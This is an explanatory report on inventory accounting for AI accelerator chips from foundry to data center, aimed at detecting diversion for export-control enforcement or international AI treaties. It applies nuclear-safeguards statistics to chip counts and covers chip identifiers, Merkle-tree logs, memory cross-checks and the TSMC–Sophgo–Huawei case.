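# Accounting for AI chips from fabrication to data center to detect diversion

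## How an AI chip gets from the factory to the data center

AI chip accounting is a proposal to keep an inventory of the processors that train and run AI models. Chip makers and sellers would record how many chips exist and who received them, and the companies that own the chips would declare what they hold. A government agency, or another body with access to both, would compare the records and look for any missing chips.

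This inventory covers AI accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors designed for the large volume of parallel arithmetic in modern AI. Examples include Nvidia's H100 and B200, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. The H100's launch price was $34,000, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI. Leading AI developers use hundreds of thousands of these chips.

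AI chips are easier to account for than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone with a copy of a trained model or a dataset can make another, while a chip has to be made in a factory and then kept somewhere with power and cooling. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made this the center of their case for governing AI through its hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, where they also discuss an international chip registry.

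### From wafer to rack

Nvidia, for example, designs the H100 but does not manufacture it, so it sends the layout files to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. For nearly all leading AI chips, that foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The first paper record is Nvidia's purchase order.

TSMC starts from a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon 300 millimeters across. Machines lay down thin films of material, print a pattern on them with light and etch away what the pattern leaves exposed. They repeat this over hundreds of steps, until the wafer carries trillions of transistors and the wiring between them. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the process as almost fully automated, with machines moving the wafers and checking them for defects. Running such a factory requires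 tracking every wafer, so a count of wafers started and finished should exist even if no regulator asks for one.

Each wafer carries the same pattern many times over. After fabrication a packaging plant cuts the wafer into rectangles, and each rectangle is a die. Some dies do not work. The plant tests them all and passes on the good ones, and the test results are the next record: they turn a number of wafers into a number of usable dies. (A foundry can also write a unique number into each die, which makes later counting much easier.)

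A bare logic die is of little use for AI without fast memory right beside it. This high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked memory dies, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of it. They ship the stacks to TSMC, which joins them to the logic die in a single unit, a step called packaging. The memory makers' delivery records therefore give a second line of evidence on how many AI chips TSMC can have finished. Converting stacks to chips takes some care, because an H100 contains six stacks even though Nvidia enables only five of them in two of the three versions that IAPS describes. Packaged chips then go through a final functional test and "burn-in", a period at extreme temperatures and voltages that weeds out weak parts. Chips that fail at this stage also drop out of the count.

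The packaged chip then goes onto a circuit board, either as a module that plugs into a server or as a card. Contract manufacturers do much of this assembly for Nvidia, so Nvidia can own a chip that is in another firm's plant. The records at this stage are work orders and stock lists, and the finished board has a serial number.

Nvidia then sells the chip, often to a server maker such as Super Micro, which builds accelerators into servers and sells the servers. Nvidia's invoice for this sale is the most important commercial record in the chain. Chip vendors book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that this customer can be a server assembler. The buyer named in Nvidia's sales ledger may therefore never run the chip. The server maker typically puts eight H100s in one machine, along with ordinary processors and networking parts, and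 gives the machine its own serial number.

Large cloud companies can buy servers directly. Smaller buyers often go through distributors and resellers, sometimes several in a row and in more than one country. The records at this stage are invoices, packing lists, export filings and customs entries. Customs entries usually give a category of goods, a quantity and a value, but don't list the chips inside. The exporting and importing countries' figures for the same trade can also differ several-fold, as Juniewicz found for servers in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*.

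The last holder is the owner, who mounts the server in a rack, connects it and enters it on an asset list. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of that year it said weeks. The owner is often not the user. OpenAI and Anthropic run mostly on chips owned by cloud companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google, so the user may appear only in a rental contract.

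Google's TPU takes a different route. Google designs the overall architecture, and Broadcom, another chip company, handles the physical design and places the orders with TSMC (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*). Google then buys the finished chips from Broadcom, historically for its own data centers. This chain has fewer places where a chip could go missing, but also fewer independent parties whose invoices could confirm what Google declares. Huawei's Ascend chips, roughly 6 percent of the AI chips sold in 2025, come from a separate manufacturing chain that Huawei built up after US controls restricted its access to TSMC. Accounting that starts at TSMC would miss any chips fabricated in that chain.

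A handful of firms make the dies and memory for AI chips, while the finished servers go to a large and changing set of buyers. It should therefore be much easier to determine how many chips exist than where they all are.

### Dies, chips, servers and H100e

The size of a shipment depends on whether you count servers, chips or dies. If a server maker ships 100 servers with eight B200s in each, the shipping papers list 100 items and the buyer has 800 chips, but TSMC made 1,600 logic dies for the order because each B200 joins two in one package. Subtracting one count from another without converting them to the same unit gives a large gap that is not evidence of missing chips.

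None of them measures how much computing the shipment can do, so analysts use the H100-equivalent (H100e) for that. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, calculates H100e by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplying the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s amount to about 2.3 million H100e.

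The choice of unit can change the picture entirely. These are Epoch AI's estimates for four products in the first quarter of 2024, with rounded numbers:

| Chip | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 551,000 | 551,000 |
| Google TPU v5e | 416,000 | 83,000 |
| Nvidia H20 (for the Chinese market) | 139,000 | 21,000 |
| AMD MI300X | 34,000 | 46,000 |

Google's chip outnumbered AMD's by twelve to one but supplied less than twice the computing power. The computing power lost when chips go missing likewise depends on their type as well as their number. A thousand missing H20s come to about 150 H100 equivalents (H100e), and a thousand TPUv7s to 2,300.

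H100e is a convenient but rough unit. It is based on paper specifications, and chips with the same peak rating can perform quite differently in practice. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity grew 2.6 times when measured by peak 8-bit operations, but 4.6 times when measured by an index of how well the hardware runs AI agents. For bookkeeping, it makes most sense to count chips, since an inspector can find a chip and read its number, and to convert to H100e only at the end, to judge how much a gap matters.

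### Diversion and the reasons to look for it

A chip is diverted when its owner, location or use differs from what was recorded or permitted. A reseller diverts servers by shipping them to a country other than the one on the paperwork. An owner can also divert servers by keeping them in the declared building but renting them to a customer the rules exclude, which a count of chips would not detect.

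One reason to track AI chips is to enforce export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. It tightened the rules in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a chip Nvidia sold to the Chinese market, and partly loosened them later that year. Restricted chips have still reached China. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report from the investigative nonprofit C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, trade data and company data to trace the likely routes, which include purchases by universities and transshipment through Southeast Asia. American officials want to learn of such cases sooner. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner) describes growing interest among US policymakers in methods that let a regulator check a chip's physical location.

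The other reason is that governments might one day agree to limit AI development, and such an agreement would fail if one party could keep a hidden stock of chips and carry on in secret. The website If Anyone Builds It, a companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI, has a draft treaty of this kind. Under the draft, parties could go on making AI chips and selling them to one another, subject to monitoring, but could not sell them to outsiders. The accompanying notes suggest starting with HBM production and logic dies and following the chips through packaging, testing and server assembly. According to the notes, the supply chain is narrow enough to make this feasible, because most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC process that probably only two or three plants can run.

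If monitoring chips and preventing smuggling prove infeasible, the notes offer a harsher alternative, a ban on making any new AI chips. Under that scheme, production can continue only if chips can be counted reliably. The narrow supply chain helps most at the factories, because two or three plants are easy to watch. The thousands of data centers and the resellers who supply them are harder to monitor, and a narrow supply chain does not reduce their number.

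An export enforcer and a treaty inspector would also need different things from the same records. The enforcer can work from leads, such as a customer who cannot produce the servers on an invoice, even if the estimate of the national total is very uncertain. The inspector must meet a much higher standard and set an upper limit on the number of chips a country might be hiding, including chips from its own factories that never crossed a border or appeared on a sales ledger.

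Both uses have drawbacks. Sastry and colleagues warn that governing AI through its hardware can expose sensitive commercial and strategic information, and that tighter control gives people more reason to evade it. They also disagree with one another about which of the measures they describe would be desirable.

### The size of the stock

Chip companies do not consistently publish exact sales, so the best public totals are estimates. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at roughly 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025. The five largest designers had also shipped about 20 million physical chips by then, but the two figures match only because the many chips weaker than an H100 roughly offset the many stronger ones. Most of Epoch AI's estimates have a 90 percent interval that spans about a factor of two, and they include chips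 that have since gone out of service.

The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of the computing power sold by the end of that year was less than a year old. You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the stock grew by 2.6 times in 2026, the rate that Li reports for the latest year, it would reach about 50 million H100e by the end of December. Broadcom alone shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, equal to a tenth of all the computing power sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which draws on customs records, estimates that 72 percent of the computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United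 States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

At any moment, a good part of this stock has been delivered but is not yet running. If chips take one quarter to go from delivery to operation, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. If they take two quarters, about 12 million were. So about 4 to 8 million H100e had left the vendors' books but were not yet running, which is six to twelve times Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China up to that date. Accounting that ignored this ordinary delay would wrongly count those chips as missing.

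Chip accounting compares the number of chips the factories made with the number inspectors can find. Suppose the packaging plant finished 1,000 chips for an order, and the owners can point to 940 in their racks. Some of the other 60 will be on dead boards in a repair depot or in servers still in crates at a warehouse. The rest may be running in an undeclared data center.

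## The accounting equation and what a gap means

The 60 chips in that example are the result of a subtraction: the chips that should be there minus the chips that somebody found. To work out how many should be there, an accountant picks an area, such as a building, a company or a country, and a period, such as a quarter. The accountant starts with the stock counted at the beginning, adds what came in, and takes away what went out and what the owner recorded as lost or destroyed. This gives the book inventory. A count of the chips actually present gives the physical inventory, and the gap between the two is the inventory difference:

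book inventory = opening stock + receipts − shipments − recorded losses

inventory difference = book inventory − physical inventory

The method comes from nuclear safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian uranium and plutonium to weapons, uses the same equation and calls the result "material unaccounted for", or MUF.

### One company, one quarter

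Take a cloud company that counts 10,000 chips on January 1 and counts again on March 31:

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 10,000 |
| Received from vendors | +2,400 |
| Sold to other companies | −640 |
| Failed and scrapped | −24 |
| **Book inventory** | **11,736** |
| Physical inventory | 11,720 |
| **Inventory difference** | **16** |

A gap of 16 chips equals two eight-chip servers. A clerk may have recorded two servers as received when the invoice came, while they were still at a freight depot. Correcting that entry would lower receipts to 2,384 and the difference to zero. The company may also have sent two servers back to the maker for repair without recording it, or an employee may have sold them. The equation gives only the size of the gap, so finding the cause requires invoices, repair tickets and interviews.

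A negative difference also needs explaining. If the company had counted 11,750 chips, it would have 14 more than its books show, so either someone forgot to enter a delivery or some of the chips belong to somebody else.

The company starts its next quarter with the 11,720 chips it counted. If nobody has explained the missing 16 by then, they are no longer in its records, and the next quarter's gap can be zero even though they are still missing. An employee who stole two servers every quarter would cause the same small gap each time. Nuclear accountants also add up the gaps over successive periods, which here would give a total of 64 chips after a year.

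Choosing the area takes as much thought as choosing the period. The IAEA requires an area where it can determine every transfer in and out and, when necessary, the stock. A company with five data centers could keep one set of books for all of them, and moving servers between them would not affect the accounts. If it kept separate books for each site, every move would need a shipment entry at one site and a receipt at the other. This would be more work, but a gap would point to a particular site.

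A company's books don't show deliveries that the company never recorded. Suppose vendors shipped it 2,480 chips that quarter, but it recorded only 2,400 because the other 80 went straight to a warehouse that it keeps off the books. The omission doesn't affect the company's own balance, so the 80 chips show up only when someone compares the vendors' shipments with the company's receipts. The IAEA does this comparison for nuclear material and calls it "transit matching". Twice a year, it sends member states the results and asks for any follow-up information it needs.

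### How large a gap has to be

At many nuclear plants the gap is never zero, even when everyone is honest. A reprocessing plant, for example, dissolves spent reactor fuel and extracts the plutonium, so the accountant has to track a liquid in tanks and pipes, and later a powder, rather than items that can be counted. The operator measures volumes and concentrations, each with some error, and some of the plutonium sticks to the equipment or leaves with the waste. According to Sandia National Laboratories' technical guide *MUF and SigmaMUF*, measurement error alone always leaves some gap, so the inspector needs a statistical test to tell a loss from that error.

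The test uses the standard deviation, σ, which measures the typical size of the gap in an honest account. Honest gaps are usually assumed to follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, centered on zero. The inspector picks a threshold and treats any larger gap as an alarm. Because 5 percent of values in this distribution lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the center, a threshold of 1.645σ produces a false alarm in 5 percent of honest accounts.

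Now suppose that someone removes an amount M. The gaps still scatter by σ, but around M instead of around zero. To catch the diversion 95 percent of the time, the inspector needs 95 percent of this shifted curve to lie above the threshold, so its center must be another 1.645σ higher:

M = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

A diversion of 3.29σ is therefore the smallest that the test detects 95 percent of the time at a 5 percent false alarm rate. The test detects a diversion of 1.645σ half the time and a diversion of σ about a quarter of the time.

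Both percentages are choices. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) reports that an expert group advising the IAEA recommended a detection probability of at least 90 to 95 percent with fewer than 5 percent false alarms. Some critics consider that too lax because inspectors would miss 5 to 10 percent of diversions. But with the same measurements, inspectors can catch more diversions only by accepting more false alarms. Cutting false alarms to 1 percent, the IAEA's example value, raises the smallest reliably detectable diversion to 3.97σ.

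False alarms interrupt plant operations, and Kuperman and colleagues warn that operators who see too many start to ignore them or even switch the detection system off. An inspector who finds a gap near the threshold must either make an accusation that may be wrong or stay silent and possibly give a diverter time to build a weapon.

### The plutonium problem

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the standard criticism of this method in 1990, in *Are IAEA Safeguards on Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?* Lyman (2005) reviews the calculation in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* The calculation is for the Rokkasho plant in Japan, which was designed to process 800 metric tons of spent fuel a year, containing roughly 7,500 kilograms of plutonium. With a measurement error of 1 percent, σ is about 75 kilograms, and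 3.29σ is 246 kilograms.

The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount that might be enough for a country to make a bomb. With one inventory a year, the accounts could be relied on to reveal a diversion only if it exceeded 30 times that amount. By the same formula, the theft of exactly 8 kilograms would set off the alarm about 6 percent of the time, only slightly more often than if nothing had been stolen.

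Taking inventory more often helps, because less plutonium passes through between counts. About 144 kilograms would pass through in a week, and 3.29σ would fall below 5 kilograms. Miller showed that weekly inventories could reveal the sudden removal of a single bomb's worth. But Kuperman and colleagues point out that an inventory at a large plant takes about a week. Fifty-two tests a year, each with a 5 percent false alarm rate, would also produce two or three false alarms a year. Designers commonly tune these tests to a 5 percent rate for the whole year instead, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Exercise 4*, a software tutorial.

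Lyman wrote the 2005 paper alone and the 2014 one with two others, so the two critical accounts are not independent. The 1 percent figure, however, comes from the IAEA, which set it in the 1970s from operating experience and still lists it for plutonium reprocessing in its current safeguards glossary. A plant that measured more accurately would improve on Miller's result in proportion to the gain in accuracy.

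Real plants have had gaps of this size. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, which started up in 1988, powder collected in the sealed boxes where workers handled it, and by 1994 the unexplained amount had reached about 69 kilograms. The instrument for measuring the stuck powder had an error of about 15 percent, so even if all 69 kilograms were in the boxes, as Lyman explains, the IAEA could not rule out that 8 kilograms had gone elsewhere. The operator spent $100 million removing the old boxes, recovering the powder and installing new equipment, and in November 1996 announced that the gap was below 10 kilograms.

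At the Thorp plant in Britain, a broken pipe leaked a solution containing an estimated 190 kilograms of plutonium. The accounting staff were the first to notice, which counts in favor of accounting as a method, but not until eight months after the leak began.

### Why chips are easier to count

The IAEA's rules on gaps depend on whether the material comes in whole pieces. A reprocessing plant is a "bulk" facility, where the IAEA expects some gap. Most reactors are "item" facilities, where fuel arrives as separate assemblies that inspectors count and identify. There the IAEA expects a gap of exactly zero, and it regards anything else as a sign of a problem to investigate, such as a bookkeeping mistake.

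A data center is an item facility in this sense. Accelerators don't evaporate or stick to pipes, and two careful people who count the same racks should get the same number. The counting error can in principle be zero, which makes 3.29σ zero as well. One missing chip then shows that something is wrong with either the stock or the records. In practice, clerks who make thousands of entries will make some mistakes, so a chip account needs some margin. The 3.29σ rule also applies wherever someone estimates the number of chips instead of counting them.

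Without measurement error, the remaining problems are false records, missing records, mislabeled chips and undeclared sites. Honest mistakes raise the difference about as often as they lower it, but someone hiding a diversion picks the false entry that brings it to zero, so a small σ doesn't protect against deliberate falsification.

Suppose the cloud company secretly sells 200 chips and records them as failed and scrapped. Book and physical inventory both fall by 200, so the difference between them doesn't change. Baker (2023) considers this trick in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, which sketches how inspectors could verify chip accounts under a treaty. He suggests having inspectors or cameras watch the destruction, or making owners store retired chips until they are obsolete.

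Nuclear inspectors face the same weakness because the operator supplies the figures in the equation. They therefore take their own measurements of a sample of the items and compare them with the operator's, which *Notes on the MUF-D statistic* describes as a protection against falsified data. The equivalent for chips is for an inspector to go to the rack and read the chip.

### Totals and identifiers

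The balance so far uses only totals, so it can show that 16 chips are missing but not which ones. If every chip has a unique number, the accountant can compare two lists instead: the numbers that should be there and the numbers that the inspector found. Some numbers may be on the books but not in the racks, and others may be in the racks but not on the books. The two methods are related in a simple way:

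gap in totals = numbers missing − numbers unexpected

The totals therefore agree whenever the number of missing chips equals the number of unexpected chips. Suppose the company secretly sells 200 chips and borrows 200 of the same model from another firm for the day of the count. The total is correct, but 200 serial numbers on the company's list match no chip in the building, and 200 chips in the building have serial numbers that are not on the list.

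The comparison of lists is much the stronger test, though it also has blind spots. Here is what each method would show for the cloud company under four different explanations:

| What happened | Gap in totals | Numbers missing | Numbers unexpected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk entered 16 chips before they arrived | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Company sold 200 chips and borrowed 200 for the count | 0 | 200 | 200 |
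| Company sold 200 chips and recorded them as scrapped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Company hid a delivery of 80 chips and never entered it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last two cases, an inspector who checks only the company's own records and chips will find no gap. To detect the false scrapping, the inspector needs evidence that the chips were destroyed, or has to find one of the "scrapped" serial numbers in a working machine elsewhere. The vendor's books will show the hidden delivery, and if they list the serial numbers, the inspector can ask to see those 80 chips.

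All of this assumes that the number on a chip belongs to that chip. The US Department of Justice (2026), in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, alleges a scheme that violated this assumption. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer, and the defendants had large numbers of them shipped on to China. They allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers, which were non-working copies, to get through the manufacturer's inspections. Before an inspection by the US Department of Commerce, one defendant and a broker allegedly removed serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and attached them to dummies and boxes. The defendants are presumed innocent.

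If the events happened as alleged, an inspector who counted boxes could have found the right total, and one who compared the stickers with the invoices might have found that they matched. Someone can move a sticker to another server, but a number written into the silicon is much harder to move, and a dummy server cannot report one at all. The number need not be impossible to forge. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that hardware for this kind of oversight should aim to be tamper-evident, so that interference leaves a trace, and that fully tamper-proof is the wrong standard.

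Identifiers also make a false declaration riskier. Baker gives the example of Russia reporting its missiles. If Russia reported only a national total, another country would need to know about many missile sites to disprove it, but if Russia reported a number for each site, a visit to one site might be enough. Similarly, to test a company's claim to own 11,736 chips, an inspector has to count nearly all of them. If the company also lists each chip's identifier and location, the inspector can ask to see a few at random, and a single chip that the company cannot produce or explain proves the list wrong.

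### Who held the chip last

Recording each chip's number also lets investigators follow one chip from holder to holder. Suppose a chip went from Nvidia to a server maker, then to a distributor, and then supposedly to a cloud company that has no record of receiving it. If the companies record only totals, a distributor that has shipped thousands of chips can say the missing one went to another customer. If they record the chip's number at each transfer, the distributor is the last confirmed holder, so an investigator can start there.

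Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a chain of custody in which the latest recorded holder is responsible for a diverted chip, which gives every company in the chain a reason to detect and discourage diversion. He also proposes random audits. He thinks a sample would probably be enough, because a data center for training frontier models needs so many chips that a diversion on that scale would be hard to miss.

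The incentive is weak when the last holder has little to lose. A large distributor has a reputation and assets at stake, but a shell company set up to take one delivery can sign for the chips, pass them on and dissolve. The record will then correctly name a company that no longer exists. The seller did hand over the chips as recorded, so under a strict reading of the rule it owes nothing. A regulator who wants sellers to check their buyers would have to make the sellers responsible for careless sales as well.

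### Chips at sites that nobody declared

Accounting cannot detect a data center that its owner never declared, because there are no records to check. Undeclared facilities were also the main weakness of nuclear safeguards. The early system concentrated on declared facilities and, as Baker recounts, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. He found no case in which a country had tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. The accounts may have deterred diversion despite their large errors, or governments may have preferred to build in secret. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA learned of the secret facilities mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies.

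Chip accounting could do better than nuclear accounting because it can start closer to the source. The standard nuclear agreements do not require accounts at uranium mines and mills, so the IAEA cannot add up all the uranium a country has mined and check whether any is missing. Nearly all leading AI chips come from a few plants, so their accounts could start at production. A chip at an undeclared site must either have been produced secretly or have left a declared site. If the factories' production records are complete, a chip that left a declared site will show up as a shortage in someone's accounts. Inspectors may then know how many chips could be in a hidden data center even if they do not know where it is.

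Scher and Thiergart (2024) apply this approach to an agreement between governments in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They would track the chips and their supply chain because they expect secret data centers to be hard to detect directly. Inspectors would first locate the chips, either through declarations and visits or at the factory, and then monitor them. Chips sold before tracking begins need a separate count. For new chips, the opening entry is the factory's output, and any chip left out of it can go to an undeclared site without causing a gap anywhere in the accounts.

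## Counting chips at the foundry and the packaging plant

The factory's operator can know exactly how many chips it made, but outsiders usually know only roughly how many wafers it processed and have to estimate the number of chips from that.

### From wafers to working dies

An H100 die measures 814 square millimeters and a 300-millimeter wafer has an area of about 70,700, so simple division gives 86.8 dies per wafer. But rectangles don't fit neatly into a circle, and a common approximation subtracts the dies that would hang over the edge:

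candidates per wafer ≈ πd²/4A − πd/√(2A) = 86.8 − 23.4 ≈ 63

Here d is the diameter of the wafer and A is the area of one die. The yield is the share of the 63 candidates that work, and foundries rarely disclose it. Out of 630,000 candidates on 10,000 wafers, 441,000 work if the yield is 70 percent and 453,600 if it is 72 percent. An estimate wrong by two points is therefore off by 12,600 dies, enough for 1,575 eight-chip servers. If two points is the standard deviation of the estimate, the smallest reliably detectable diversion under the 3.29σ rule is about 41,000 dies, or 9 percent of the output.

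The foundry can avoid this error because it doesn't need to estimate the yield. Before the wafer is cut, a machine touches probes to the contacts of each die, tests it, and saves the result with the die's row and column. Adding up the passes gives an exact count, which an inspector with access to the log can use instead of a yield estimate.

The log also has weaknesses. Chip designers build in spare circuits, so they can switch off a faulty part of a die and still sell it, sometimes as a weaker product. The account therefore has to follow every die that leaves the plant, whatever its grade. An employee could also log good dies as failures and take them, which is another form of false scrapping. At a 70 percent yield, 10,000 wafers produce 189,000 rejects, so logging a few thousand good dies as failures would barely change the total. To prevent this, the plant could keep the machine's raw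 test results and have someone count the rejects before they are destroyed.

JP Morgan estimates, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, that a wafer takes about three months to become finished chips at TSMC and about eight months on a similar process at SMIC, China's leading foundry. A foundry that starts 10,000 wafers a month and takes three months to finish them always has about 30,000 in progress, with room for 1.9 million H100-sized dies. Inspectors have to count these wafers as part of the opening stock, or the first quarter's output will have no recorded source.

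### Chips with two dies

For two-die chips such as Nvidia's Blackwell, the simplest rule is to count dies until the packaging plant joins them, then count packaged chips and record which dies went into each one.

Suppose a plant receives 20,000 Blackwell dies, two of which go into each B200. It completes 9,700 working B200s, ruins 200 packages during assembly and has 200 loose dies left in stock. The working chips contain 19,400 dies and the ruined packages contain 400, so with the 200 in stock, all 20,000 are accounted for. Someone who halved the number of dies received but forgot about the ruined packages and the stock would wrongly conclude that 300 chips were missing.

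Press reports can mix counts of dies and chips. In late 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies across the whole Ascend line, according to RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*. Each 910C contains two dies, so 600,000 chips would use 1.2 million dies. Both figures describe the same plan, so reading both as chip counts would overstate it considerably.

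### The number in the silicon

An electronic chip identifier (ECID) is a number burned into the die. Naci Cankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* explains that it typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer. It therefore identifies one entry in the foundry's test log. If a working chip has the ECID of a die that the log lists as a failure, someone has falsified the log.

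The machine writes the number during the wafer test, before packaging, by blowing tiny fuses in the silicon. An inspector reads it by connecting a standard adapter to the chip's test port, a set of four or five pins on the circuit board. The inspector can do this without opening the package, but needs the vendor's help if the vendor has locked the port on finished products.

A blown fuse cannot be restored, so someone with access to the chip could garble the number by blowing more fuses but could not change it to a number of their choice. For that they would have to strip off the packaging, rewire the circuit with a focused ion beam and repackage the chip, which would be a lot of work for one chip and impractical for ten thousand. Cankaya points out that a laboratory can look for signs of repackaging.

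Copying a chip's ECID is easier than changing it. The ECID is not secret, so someone could build a dummy device that reports a real chip's number to an inspector. Inspectors would detect the fraud if they read the same number in two places, but not if the real chip is in a data center that nobody inspects.

### A fingerprint of the chip list

The log is useful only if nobody rewrites it later. Cankaya worries that smugglers could bribe a TSMC employee to delete diverted chips' numbers from it, or that a government could pressure the company to do so. He proposes that TSMC publish a short fingerprint of the log, which would expose any later change without disclosing the log.

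The fingerprint is the root of a Merkle tree. TSMC would first put each chip's number through a hash function, which turns any text into a short string that nobody can feasibly turn back into the text. It would then join the strings in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until one string was left, the root. Changing even one chip number would therefore change the root. Web browsers already use the same method to check public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

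TSMC would publish a new root each time it added a batch of chips, but not the batch's size, so outsiders would not learn the number of chips or TSMC's yield. If an inspector asked about a particular chip, TSMC could show that chip's number and the strings needed to rebuild the path to the root. For a list of 20 million chips, that takes about 25 strings, less than a kilobyte. Chip numbers follow a predictable pattern, so TSMC should add a secret random number to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise someone who received a few of the strings could identify neighboring chips by guessing their numbers.

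The root would show that the list hasn't changed since publication, but not that it was complete or where any of the chips went. If an employee left 5,000 chips off the list before publication, the tree would still be consistent. Cankaya considers this scenario contrived, because someone would have had to arrange secret production before governments had much interest in it. That is a good argument for chips made up to now, but a weaker one for chips made after a treaty, when everyone knows what the list is for. Even then, leaving chips off would be risky, because the discovery of any chip missing from the tree would reveal the omission.

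Some of what Cankaya writes about TSMC is inference. Despite his title, he says only that the record exists "in all likelihood" and that he "would be surprised" if TSMC had no unique chip numbers. He reasons that an industry standard for ECIDs has existed since 2013 and that a foundry needs such numbers to trace defects. Both points make the record likely, but the existence of a standard doesn't prove that every AI chip follows it. Some chip designers may also have another company test their wafers, and that company could hold part of the record. His evidence of insider risk is the detention of three people in Taiwan in August 2025, including current and former TSMC employees, who allegedly stole secrets of a new manufacturing process. The alleged theft would have involved copying documents rather than altering production records.

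### Memory as a second count

Inspectors can check TSMC's reported output against the memory makers' sales records. The standard H100 has five working stacks of HBM, so 441,000 chips require at least 2.2 million stacks. To make another 12,600 chips in secret, TSMC would need at least 63,000 more stacks, and Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron would have invoices for them. The total number of stacks limits the number of chips, whatever the yield.

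The comparison needs corrections because the number of HBM stacks varies by chip model, some stacks are still in storage, and packaging ruins a few. A small number of accelerators use no HBM. Cerebras, for example, makes one chip from a whole wafer and puts the memory on the chip.

Packaging records provide another count. When TSMC does the packaging, this count is less independent because TSMC keeps both sets of records. An outside packaging firm such as Amkor or ASE has its own delivery notes, so its count is a better check.

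Memory counts also reveal little about unpackaged dies. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million AI dies in 2025, enough for 750,000 two-die chips. SemiAnalysis expected a shortage of HBM to limit Huawei to 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips. If so, around a million dies would have been left over. Huawei could not use them for AI until it found memory for them, but an inspector who relied on HBM deliveries would not know they existed.

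### The TSMC dies in Huawei's chips

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, found a TSMC die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, then one of China's most advanced AI chips. US export rules bar TSMC from making chips for Huawei, and TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020.

The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. A letter from the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) describes Sophgo as a front company that ordered the wafers as if they were for its own products and diverted them to Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Sophgo has denied doing any business with Huawei. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, and in November 2024 the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI-capable chips made on 7-nanometer or finer processes to China. Two months later the department put Sophgo on its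 trade blacklist. A year after the first discovery, TechInsights found TSMC dies in several samples of the newer 910C, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, estimated that TSMC made nearly three million of these dies, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips don't end up in China* gives a lower figure, enough silicon for around a million two-die chips, or two million dies. The House committee's letter puts the value of the wafers at roughly $500 million. Epoch AI gives the size of the 910C's dies as about 665 square millimeters, so a wafer has room for about 80. Three million working dies would then take at least 37,500 wafers, at no more than about $13,300 each. That is a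 believable price for TSMC's 7-nanometer process, so the higher count is consistent with the dollar figure.

TSMC's penalty is still undecided. In April 2025, people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more, since the law allows up to twice the value of the transactions. The committee's letter of August 2026 still referred to a potential penalty. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls, has used the maximum before. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) reports that the equipment maker agreed in February 2026 to pay over $252 million for unlawful shipments to SMIC worth about $126 million.

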